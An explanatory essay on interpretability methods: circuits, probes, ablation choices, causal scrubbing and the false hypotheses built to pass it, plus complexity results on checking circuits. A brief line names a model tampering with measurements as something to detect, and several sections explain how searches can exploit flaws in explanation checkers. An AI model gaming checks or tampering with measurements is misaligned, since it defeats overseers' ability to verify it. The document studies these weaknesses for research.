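# Separating the search for explanations from their evaluation in interpretability

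## Finding an explanation and checking it are separate steps

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. The network does this through a long series of arithmetic steps. The intermediate results are called activations, and the parts of the network that produce them are called components. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the main components are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position. Each component takes its input from the residual stream, a running total to which it adds its own output. Anyone with a copy of the network can record all the activations, but they come without labels. An explanation is a claim about how the activations produce some behaviour.

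The search step proposes an explanation, which can come from an optimisation algorithm or a person with a hunch. A separate check then gives the explanation a score or a verdict. The check should measure faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation matches what the network computes, rather than how plausible it sounds. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, then validate the description. They complain that researchers have often skipped validation and treated hypotheses as conclusions.

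### Four kinds of explanation

A circuit is a subset of the network's components, and of the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a given behaviour. Researchers found the early ones by hand. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) does it by pruning. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection it swaps in the signal from a corrupted prompt, one that lacks the relevant information, and it deletes the connection if the output changes by less than some threshold. To check the result, one disables everything outside the circuit and looks at how much of the behaviour survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a common form of the score:

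faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is average performance on the task, M is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with everything disabled. A circuit that recovers the full performance scores 1, but Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. Someone therefore has to choose a passing score.

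A causal graph is a small algorithm, written as variables and their dependencies, together with a claim about where each variable is represented in the network. Usually a person proposes the algorithm, and an optimiser then searches for an alignment map, a function that matches activations to the algorithm's variables. Researchers check the result with an interchange intervention. They overwrite the activations that supposedly hold a variable with the values those activations take on another input, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

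A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Training the probe is the search, and accuracy on new examples is the usual check. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and observe the effects downstream.

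An explanation can also be a plain sentence, such as "this neuron responds to the names of cities". A person or a language model writes it after looking at the inputs that activate the neuron most. To check it, a person or model uses the sentence to predict the neuron's activation on other inputs. The check matters because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, looking at the top inputs can produce a plausible sentence even for an arbitrarily chosen direction in the activations.

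All four use the same loop. The search proposes a candidate, the checker scores it, and the candidate is kept or discarded. ACDC repeats this loop for every connection. In gradient-based methods, each training step proposes a slightly different candidate.

### Ablation

Many of these scores use ablation, which replaces a component's activation to test whether it matters. The result depends on the replacement value. Suppose an attention head outputs 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the other half. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which changes nothing on half of the inputs. Mean ablation sets it to 5, a value the head never produces. Resampling ablation sets it to the head's output on another input, which is a realistic value (0 or 10) but may come from the other half of the inputs.

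Researchers disagree about which value to use when ablating part of a network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation and lists the existing objections to it: it can push the network into states that never occur, shift measured performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the network depends on. The paper reports that even one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing, a stricter test, was much harder to satisfy, and argues that the loss from using mean ablation instead is tolerable.

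The choice of ablation method affects the score. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, by the effect of ablating each one alone. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resample ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the ablation method is reported with it.

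### How a check goes wrong

A false rejection happens when a correct explanation fails the check. This can easily happen in networks because other components sometimes partly compensate for an ablated one, so a head that normally performs a function can appear uninvolved in it.

A false acceptance happens when a wrong explanation passes the check. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a large source of false acceptances in ordinary practice. The search method ACDC selects individual connections, but most circuit studies test a circuit that keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections, because the tested circuit was larger than the one the search had proposed.

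How much it matters that a checker accepts a false explanation depends on the search. A lazy search stops at the easiest explanation that passes, so it goes wrong where a false explanation passes and is easier to find than the true one. An adversarial search deliberately looks for false explanations that pass, and it needs only one flaw in the checker. Optimising against the checker's score falls somewhere in between, because it isn't intended to deceive but will exploit a flaw if that raises the score.

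Complexity theory has names for the two parties: a prover, who is strong and supplies evidence, and a verifier, who is weaker and checks it. Completeness means that the prover can get true claims accepted. Soundness means that false claims fail whatever the prover does. That last clause is demanding, since a low error rate on typical proposals doesn't satisfy it. (The circuit literature also uses the word "completeness", for something else: ablating the circuit itself should hurt the network about as much as ablating everything.)

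### What the score has to do with the search

A paper can report the score that its search optimised, the same score on data the search didn't use, or the result of a different kind of test. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) can be used to illustrate all three.

The researchers gave Pythia-410M, a small open language model, prompts that contained 200 symbols, a mix of Bs and Cs. They measured how its preference between two answer words shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. A greedy search then selected up to 12 attention heads, scoring each candidate together with the heads already selected. The score averaged how much of the shift disappeared when the researchers set these heads' outputs to zero and how closely the shift returned when they patched in the heads' mean outputs from the opposite count.

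A high value of this score is weak evidence when measured on the prompts used in the search, because the search may have exploited quirks of those prompts that also raise the score. Li and colleagues used separate batches for evaluation, but in three of their four symbol orderings the counts completely determine the prompt, so the evaluation batch repeated the same prompts. In the random ordering, which is the informative one, ablating the chosen heads removed 87% of the shift at the original counts and an average of 79% at counts not used in the selection, so the result mostly held up.

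In the last test, the model read sixteen reports in ordinary English, some saying that an item was open and others that it was closed, and answered whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating eight heads that the search had picked using only symbolic yes/no prompts cut accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random sets of eight heads from the same layers cut it by 0.8 points. The search had never optimised accuracy on English reports, so overfitting to the symbolic prompts can't explain the gap. But the test supports a different claim, that these heads influence both tasks, and doesn't show what they compute.

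### Two bits that are always equal

Even a clean separation between search and check can fail. Suppose a network takes two input bits, x1 and x2, and outputs x1. In the dataset, the two bits are equal on every input.

| Input (x1, x2) | In the dataset? | Network's output | Prediction of "it reads x1" | Prediction of "it reads x2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
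| (1, 0) | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both explanations predict every output in the dataset. Held-out data from the same source can't distinguish them, because its bits are equal too. A probe for x2 reaches perfect accuracy on the network's activations. Replacing the activation that carries the bit with its value from another input in the dataset doesn't distinguish the explanations either, because both predict the same new output.

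So the checker gives both a perfect score, and the search's bias determines which one gets reported. A search that goes through the bits from left to right and stops at the first one that passes will report x1, which is right only by luck. A search from right to left will report x2. An adversarial search can choose x2 without any special trick to pass the check.

One input with unequal bits rules out the false explanation. On (1, 0), the network outputs 1, but the explanation predicts 0. A resampling ablation can create such an input if it swaps one input bit and leaves the other unchanged. With more equal-bit inputs or a higher pass mark, the two explanations would still have tied.

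Real networks have ties like this, and some are worse. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, and each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 alignment maps that scored perfectly under interchange interventions, including maps for both algorithms. Testing more inputs can't break the tie, because XOR has only four input pairs and the test already covered them all. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. This matters to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs, though Méloux and colleagues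 acknowledge that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

Makou and colleagues saw the search's bias in larger models. They ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and varied only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The 75 resulting circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, but they worked on each other's inputs. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Their explanation is that many connections are individually dispensable, so small differences in the inputs determine which ones greedy pruning keeps.

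### Proof checkers

In formal mathematics, a biased search for proofs can waste computing time but does no other damage. Lean is a programming language for writing formal theorems and proofs, and a small program at its core, the kernel, checks the proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the kernel is kept small so that a user can extract a finished proof and verify it without trusting the much larger software that helped to build it. The proposed proofs can come from a mathematician or from a language model that produces nonsense most of the time. This works because the formal statement fixes what an accepted proof establishes and because the kernel is sound.

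The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the tool builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel or an independent checker, and confirms that it proves that exact theorem. The user still has to check that the theorem means what it appears to mean.

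The kernel has also had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The disproof exploited a flaw that let a malicious program get any statement past the kernel, even under comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The developers pushed a fix an hour after the bug report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Weeks later Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsense proof with Lean's check marks beside it, made possible by a flaw outside the kernel in a function that slices strings. People found these false acceptances with AI help, but each came from a definite error in a program, which the developers could find and repair.

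The checker made no error when it passed "It reads x2". It correctly established that the output equals x2 on every input in the dataset. The mistake was to infer from this what the network reads. People also want to draw broad conclusions from a circuit's faithfulness score, which applies only to one dataset, one ablation and one measure of performance. To make an untrusted search harmless, an explanation checker would need a formal statement close to what people want to know, and a test that no false explanation can pass. Which of the checkers that researchers use on neural networks come close to that?

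## Counterexamples built by hand against causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposed a general test for explanations of neural networks in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Until then, researchers had mostly invented a new check for each explanation. In causal scrubbing, researchers state an explanation precisely, and an algorithm works out which changes to the network would be harmless if the explanation were true, makes them all at once, and measures how much the network's performance drops. The team considered whether this could check explanations the way Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs. They concluded that it couldn't, and built false explanations that pass the test.

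### Stating the hypothesis

The test needs a formal version of the explanation, which the team calls a hypothesis. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues write it as a triple, h = (G, I, c), in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft of the same work.

G is a graph of the network's computation. Each node is a step, and the arrows show which steps feed into which. G usually includes the loss calculation, which measures how wrong the network's output is. Researchers can rewrite G, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the new graph gives the same output as the original on every input in the dataset. The interpretation, I, is a graph whose nodes compute things a person can name. The correspondence, c, matches each node of I to a different node of G and preserves the arrows.

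The correspondence specifies where the network represents a value, but not how. So the test checks the fairly weak claim that if two inputs give a node of I the same value, their activations at the matching node of G are interchangeable.

In the team's main example, an input consists of three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, and a true-or-false label. G has nodes A, B and C, which all feed into a node D. The hypothesis is that A computes whether z1 is greater than 3, B computes whether z2 is greater than 3, and D computes whether at least one of these is true. C and z3 have no counterpart in I, which amounts to claiming that they don't matter.

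### Swapping activations

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. Suppose it draws (5, 6, 7), labelled "true", as its reference input.

1. D should be true for this input, so the algorithm picks a random input from the dataset for which D should also be true. Say it picks (1, 9, 2), which should make A false and B true.
2. For A, it needs an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) about A, such as (2, 8, 8). It keeps z1 = 2 and takes the other two numbers from a random input, because A supposedly ignores them.
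3. For B, it does the same with z2, using an input such as (7, 4, 1).
4. For C, it uses the activation from a random input.
5. It runs D on this mixture and scores the result against the original label.

If the hypothesis is correct, the swaps should not increase the loss. The algorithm repeats the procedure for many reference inputs and averages the loss. When a node affects the output along several paths, the algorithm uses separate inputs for each path, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

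The team usually reports the result as a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

Here L_random is the loss after shuffling the labels, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_original is the untouched network's loss. A score of 100% means the swaps left the average loss unchanged, and scores can be negative or above 100%. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters at every node allows no real swaps, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. A high score therefore means little unless the hypothesis allows many swaps.

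### Why the method resamples

Redwood Research argues that resampling is the most direct test of the claim that a component doesn't matter. People who make this claim usually mean that the component's activations carry no information relevant to the behaviour, not that they could take any value, since enormous values would wreck the network. Resampling only breaks the connection between the activations and the current input, whereas zero and mean ablation test a slightly different network.

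The team's toy example shows how this can produce a false acceptance. It uses a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off. The network normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but when M2 is off it uses a backup, M3. If researchers set M2 to zero, M3 takes over and M2 looks unimportant. If they resample M2 instead, M3 stays inactive while M2 supplies the wrong information, and performance drops.

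Mean ablation can mislead in either direction. Suppose setting an irrelevant module to its mean happens to raise a network's numerical answers. The module will look useful on data where the network already guesses too high, and removing it will look like an improvement on data where the network guesses too low.

### The parenthesis checker

The first case study was a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. It classifies 99.99% of the random test strings correctly. The team had already studied it by other means, and their explanation consisted of three claims. Each head's name gives its layer number and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero.

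1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string has equally many opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the first parenthesis and from head 0.0, which computes the proportion of parentheses that are open.
3. Head 2.1 combines separate checks made at each position in the string.

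| Claims tested | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.0003 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% |
| None (shuffled labels) | 4.30 | 0% |

The score fell as the team added claims, because each claim permits more swaps and so exposes more errors. Under the full hypothesis, a single run combined activations from up to 51 different strings.

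It's hard to say whether 72% is good. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignores the string and always gives a 26% chance of "balanced" has a loss of 0.57, which would score 87% on the same scale. The team acknowledged that the final scrubbed network has a worse loss than a constant guess, but still considered the result meaningful. The network is very confident, so its loss is large when the swaps make it wrong. The scrubbed network is still more accurate, at 82% against 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

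The study also showed that a slightly wrong claim can easily score well. The first version of claim 1 left out the check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and it scored 88%. Adding this check raised the score to 93%. The team noted that they couldn't have told from the 88% alone that anything needed fixing.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and "Durs" has just appeared again, the head attends to what followed "Durs" last time and makes "ley" a more likely prediction. In the standard account, a previous-token head in an earlier layer marks each token (a word or piece of a word) with the token before it. The induction head then attends to a token whose mark matches the current token, and copies that marked token as the prediction.

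*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) tested this account on a two-layer, attention-only network with eight heads per layer. An attention head matches a query from the current position against keys from earlier positions, and copies values from the positions that match. The naive hypothesis was that queries and values depend only on the tokens themselves, and keys only on the previous-token head.

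Replacing the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages give the share of that gap that a hypothesis recovers, so they can't be compared with the parenthesis scores, which use a different zero point.

Tested separately, the claims about values, keys and queries recovered 90%, 79% and 51%. Tested together they recovered 35%, which is roughly what some of the people behind the original work on induction heads had guessed in advance. The researchers then revised the hypothesis:

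| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Naive account | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, but with attention patterns from another text | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys also draw on the last three tokens | 76% |
| 3. For queries and keys, four first-layer heads run without any swaps | 91% |
| 4. As in 2, but for queries, three heads that look for repeats of the current token behave as if they attended only to that token | 86% |
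| 5. As in 4, but for keys, the previous-token head has "typical" and "atypical" positions | 89% |

The naive account was clearly incomplete, and the score helped the researchers find out where. But they used the same score to guide their extensive revisions and to report the result, so it is unclear what 86% means.

Ordinary overfitting is probably a small worry, because the researchers made only a handful of edits and based most of them on what the heads attended to. The final hypothesis would probably score about the same on similar text.

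The bigger problem is that a score can rise for several reasons. The first three revisions let more information through, which usually raises the score whether or not the researchers have understood anything new. Revision 4 is more informative in this respect, because the researchers accepted a five-point drop to make a more specific claim. Revision 5 treats a word that makes the head look one token back as equivalent to a word that makes it look two back. The researchers described this revision as "clearly somewhat wrong", but it gained three points. The score measures how much performance survives the swaps, but it doesn't show whether an edit helped by being true, by claiming less, or by exploiting a flaw in the test.

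Flaws in causal scrubbing matter more when the search for explanations is stronger. Redwood Research also wanted to use causal scrubbing inside automated searches, and had already tried some. An optimiser could try thousands of edits, even if there were no independent reason to think any of them correct.

### The hash-guessing game

The team built a false hypothesis that makes a network look much better than it is. The network receives a number and a mode, which is equally likely to be EASY or HARD. It must either guess the last bit of the number's hash (a scrambled version of the number) or answer "I don't know".

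| Mode | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The network can't compute hashes, so its guesses are right half the time. Guessing earns an average of 0.5 in EASY mode and −5 in HARD mode. The network's best strategy is therefore to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode, which earns (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25 on average.

The false hypothesis is that the network outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. To test it, causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that should give the same output under the hypothesis. If the network guesses 0 and 1 equally often, half the replacements are EASY and half are HARD, whatever the original mode.

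| Original input | Replacement | Network's answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARD | HARD | "I don't know" | 0 |
| HARD | EASY | the correct bit | 10 |
| EASY | HARD | "I don't know" | 0 |
| EASY | EASY | the same guess as before | 0.5 |

The four cases are equally common, so the scrubbed network earns (0 + 10 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 2.625, more than ten times what the real network earns.

The problem comes from the second row. If the correct answer to a HARD input is 1, the algorithm looks for inputs that should also produce a 1, and these include EASY inputs on which the network happens to output 1. The network has still learned nothing about hashes. The algorithm computed the correct answer to apply the hypothesis, then passed it to the network through its choice of replacement.

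A careful researcher would notice that 2.625 is far above 0.25 and reject the hypothesis for being too good. But in a larger network, the surplus can hide other mistakes. Suppose the network plays this game and also does a second task, and its score is the sum of the two. A hypothesis could include the false claim about the game, omit a mechanism that adds 2.375 points on the second task, and still match the total exactly.

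### Errors that cancel

Something similar can happen when a hypothesis leaves out components that lower the network's performance. Networks sometimes have a useful heuristic and other components that suppress it when it doesn't apply. For example, some heads in GPT-2 small make the correct name less likely in the name-completion task. On inputs where the heuristic does apply, suppressing it only lowers performance. Suppose that on these inputs the heuristic adds 7 points, a second mechanism adds 2, and the suppressing heads subtract 2. A hypothesis that mentions only the heuristic predicts a total of 7, which is exactly right, although it omits two of the three mechanisms.

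Correlated noise can also make a scrubbed network look too good. When one neuron represents several features, the features interfere with each other. Suppose this interference adds two error terms to the output that are always equal, each with variance 1. Their sum has variance 4. If the hypothesis lets the algorithm draw the two terms from different inputs, they become independent and the variance of their sum falls to 2. With a squared-error loss, the scrubbed network then appears to do better than the original.

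This happened in the parenthesis study, where an early version of claim 3 scored 77%. The team then made the claim more specific by naming the three terms in head 2.1's input that mattered, and allowed the algorithm to take each term from a different string. A more specific claim should be less likely to pass, but the score rose to 84%. Head 2.1 was also responding to other signs of imbalance that the hypothesis didn't mention, and mixing terms from different strings obscured those signs. The team concluded that the improvement wasn't legitimate.

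*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on small artificial graphs whose workings were known. Causal scrubbing did well on hypotheses that were wrong but not designed to exploit its weaknesses. In one experiment, the graph added four digits in a fixed order, and each of 24 hypotheses described a different possible order. Hypotheses further from the truth generally got a worse loss.

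However, two false hypotheses also passed perfectly. In one case, the task is to compute XOR, but the network just returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second. To test this hypothesis, causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and picks the first at random.

| Input | Correct answer | Network's error | Average error after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
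| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The dataset contains every possible input, and the false hypothesis gets the network's output wrong on half of them. It still passes because the algorithm compares averages, and the swaps make the network worse on two inputs and better on the other two.

This network is no better than chance, so the researchers added a more realistic case. The task is to sum a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1, and the network's answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores the last entry. After swapping, the error is 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random labels. When a network makes mistakes, swapping can reduce some errors and increase others without changing the average, so the researchers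 recommend looking at the loss on individual examples.

Comparing individual examples would have caught both cases, but it would also penalise a hypothesis for leaving out noise. The Redwood team used averages because some of what a network does is noise, and an explanation of why the network performs well shouldn't have to predict that noise on every input.

Other false or empty explanations can pass even without cancellation. As in the example with two equal bits, the method can't distinguish features that always occur together in the dataset. Rewriting G can also let such explanations pass. A researcher can replace the whole network with a lookup table of its outputs, and the hypothesis that it looks up the answers will pass. *Practical pitfalls* gives a milder example, in which a graph computes whether 1/x0 is less than 1/x1 and the hypothesis is that it computes whether x0 is greater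 than x1. The two comparisons are equivalent for positive numbers, so the hypothesis scores perfectly even though the steps differ. Breaking the hypothesis into smaller steps can expose the difference, because the algorithm then also tests the intermediate values.

Switching to a related method wouldn't remove the problem. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions* (2023) looked at three such tests, one of them based on causal abstraction, and found that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

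### Adding an adversary

The Redwood team suspected that no efficient checker could reject every false explanation, and guessed that the problem was NP-hard. They proposed letting an explanation stand until an adversary overturns it. The adversary may add true or false details to the explanation, and if an addition changes the score considerably, the original left out something important.

The adversary adds details by joining two hypotheses, so that a swap is permitted only if both hypotheses permit it. Equivalently, each node of the joined interpretation holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis, and two inputs are interchangeable only if both values match.

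In the hash-guessing game, the adversary can add that the mode matters. The algorithm can then replace HARD inputs only with other HARD inputs, for which the network outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. It can replace EASY inputs only with EASY inputs that lead to the same guess, for an average score of 0.5. The overall average falls from 2.625 to 0.25, which exposes the false hypothesis. In the example with the suppressing heads, adding those heads lowers the predicted total from 7 to 5. In the parenthesis study, the adversary can require all the terms to come from the same string, which brings the score back down to 77%.

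The XOR case requires a more specific addition. If the adversary adds that the first bit matters, no real swaps remain and the average error is still 0.5. But it can add that the first bit matters only when the second bit is 0. The inputs 00 and 10 then keep their original error of 0, while 01 and 11 still average 0.5, so the overall error drops to 0.25. No such addition undermines the true hypothesis, that the network returns the first bit, because changing the second bit never affects the output.

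The join therefore handles these examples, but only if someone finds the right detail to add. The checker's approval is only as reliable as this search for objections, which must be as clever as the search for false explanations. The adversary also needs limits. If researchers deliberately leave noise out of a hypothesis, the adversary can restore it on just those inputs where it happens to help, and the score will change even though the hypothesis is missing nothing systematic.

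Another option raised in the discussion of *Practical pitfalls* was to judge a hypothesis by the worst experiment it permits instead of the average. The paper's authors agreed that this would avoid their examples, but they expected it to fail in other ways and to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

A more basic problem stopped the team from finishing the repair. The adversary may want to rewrite G in a way that doesn't fit the original hypothesis. Suppose a network computes a + b + c. The original hypothesis groups the sum as (a + b) + c and permits swaps of a + b. The adversary's objection concerns b + c, so it needs the grouping a + (b + c). Neither graph contains the other's intermediate value, so it isn't clear which swaps a joined hypothesis should permit. In this small case, one could split the sum into three separate terms, but the team had no general method for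 combining incompatible graphs. The Alignment Research Center, whose work on heuristic arguments inspired much of this approach, had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it.

Forbidding rewrites wouldn't be a good solution, because the team found rewrites very important in practice. They also had no settled way to reward specific hypotheses over vague ones, though they considered limiting how much information a hypothesis could preserve. They expected that an adversarial process would by default produce explanations too complicated for people to understand, but this bothered them less because they hoped other programs could use the explanations.

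### What the authors made of it later

A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote in the comments that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. They would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. The scores they got were much lower, so they could call the explanations only "partially correct", and they didn't know whether such explanations would be useful for making AI safe.

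They suggested using the causal scrubbing score to search for explanations and a different test to judge them. For example, the test could be whether people can use an explanation to construct inputs that fool the network, or to tell apart cases where the network reaches its answers in different ways. The score could then have flaws, as long as they didn't also affect the final test.

Buck Shlegeris, another listed author, or possibly the same one, was more pessimistic in a later review. He still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone has explained. But he thought its main contribution was negative, in that it had shown that the standard account of induction heads was too simple, had given mediocre results on the name-completion circuit, and had contributed to the team's decision to abandon interpretability a few months later. He believed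 that nobody had produced, or would produce, a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. If so, measuring faithfulness wasn't very important, and researchers should test their methods on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements.

He also thought few people had adopted the method because it was annoying to implement and made their explanations look bad.

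Others in the thread mildly disagreed. One had used their own version of causal scrubbing to check published explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic, and the explanations had held up well. Researchers had also used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. These were all toy networks, so the results don't contradict Shlegeris's main claim. Thomas Kwa asked whether Shlegeris's pessimism extended to unlabelled circuits, such as those that ACDC finds, if they helped with some practical task. Another participant took Shlegeris to mean explanations that people can fully understand, and had no strong opinion about unlabelled circuits. An earlier commenter had worried that causal scrubbing is too strict about what counts as a circuit. It is reasonable to worry about false rejections, but a less strict test wouldn't prevent false acceptances.

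In 2026 Anthropic tested whether interpretability tools help an AI agent predict another model's behaviour, and found no net benefit with two target models and three families of predictor. The tools helped in some cases, but in others they missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Their output usually included both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that drove it, which the agent could generally see already, but almost never identified the feature as the cause.

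## Proofs about the cost of finding and checking explanations

The Redwood team guessed that no efficient checker rejects every false explanation. Part of that guess is a theorem for circuits in complexity theory, the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n². P is the class of yes-or-no problems with such an algorithm.

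### NP, coNP and the level above

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a checker can verify in polynomial time. One example is CLIQUE, the problem of deciding whether a group contains k people who all know each other, given a list of who knows whom. Finding those k people may take a very long search, but checking a proposed set only requires looking at each pair. Questions in NP have the form "there exists a y such that the check succeeds", where y is the proof.

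In coNP, every "no" has a short proof instead. The questions have the form "for all y, the check succeeds". An example is whether a logical formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that it is false for all values of its variables. A single assignment that makes the formula true proves that the answer is no. Proving a yes might require checking all 2^n assignments of the n variables, and most theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability.

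The class Σ2, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains questions of the form "is there a y such that, for all z, the check succeeds?" One example starts with an always-true formula made of terms joined by "or" and asks whether some k of those terms are enough to keep it always true. Even after someone names the k terms, checking that the shorter formula is true under every assignment is a coNP question.

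A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. "Hard" and "complete" have the same meanings for the other classes. Theorists prove hardness with a reduction, a procedure that turns any instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but nearly everyone in the field believes they do.

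The place of "this circuit explains the model" among these classes depends on which inputs the claim covers, and on whether someone has already proposed a circuit:

| Claim | Form | Class |
|---|---|---|
| This circuit gives the model's output on this input | run both | P |
| This circuit gives the model's output on every input | for all x | coNP |
| Some circuit of at most k neurons does so on this input | there exists C | NP |
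| Some circuit of at most k neurons does so on every input | there exists C, for all x | Σ2 |

### A formula inside the model

The problem in the coNP row is as hard as any problem in coNP. The proof starts with any formula F over the bits v2, …, vn and builds a model that outputs v1 XOR F(v2, …, vn). A neural network can compute this without being much larger than the formula, because single neurons can act as logic gates. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 whenever its total is negative computes "and" if it has two input weights of 1 and a bias of −1.

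Now someone proposes a circuit that keeps v1 and fixes F's output to 0, as zero ablation would. The circuit always outputs v1, while the model outputs v1 where F is 0 and the opposite bit where F is 1. The two therefore agree on all inputs exactly when F is unsatisfiable. A checker that could quickly decide whether they agree for every network could also quickly decide whether any given formula is unsatisfiable, and P would equal NP.

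This reverses the usual picture of NP, in which a solution is hard to find but easy to verify. A single input on which the circuit and the model disagree is enough to refute a false explanation of this kind, but a true one may have no short proof. This is a good reason to let an explanation stand until an adversary overturns it, as the Redwood team proposed. However, an adversary's failure is only weak evidence that the explanation is true, because finding such an input can be as hard as finding a satisfying assignment.

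For example, F could be 1 only when 40 input bits spell out a particular password. A million random inputs would include the password with a probability of about one in a million, so the false explanation would almost certainly pass. (Someone who read the weights could spot this particular formula easily. The theorem only rules out a fast method that works for every network.)

### The cost of finding a circuit

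Checking that a small circuit is right on all inputs is a "for all" problem, and searching for such a circuit puts a "there exists" in front of it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified the computational complexity of this and many related searches. They studied multilayer perceptrons, with every neuron as a component. In most of their problems, the searcher deletes neurons, and the remaining ones must give exactly the same output as before. "Local" problems concern known inputs, usually just one, and "global" problems concern all possible inputs.

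| What the search looks for | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: at most k neurons that reproduce the output alone | NP-complete | Σ2-complete |
| Minimal sufficient circuit: as above, and no part of it would do | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Quasi-minimal circuit: any size, with one neuron known to be indispensable | polynomial time | open |
| Ablation: at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
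| Patching: at most k neurons whose activations from another input carry over that input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary set: at most k neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Concept neurons: at least k neurons that are active on one list of inputs and not on another | polynomial time | open |

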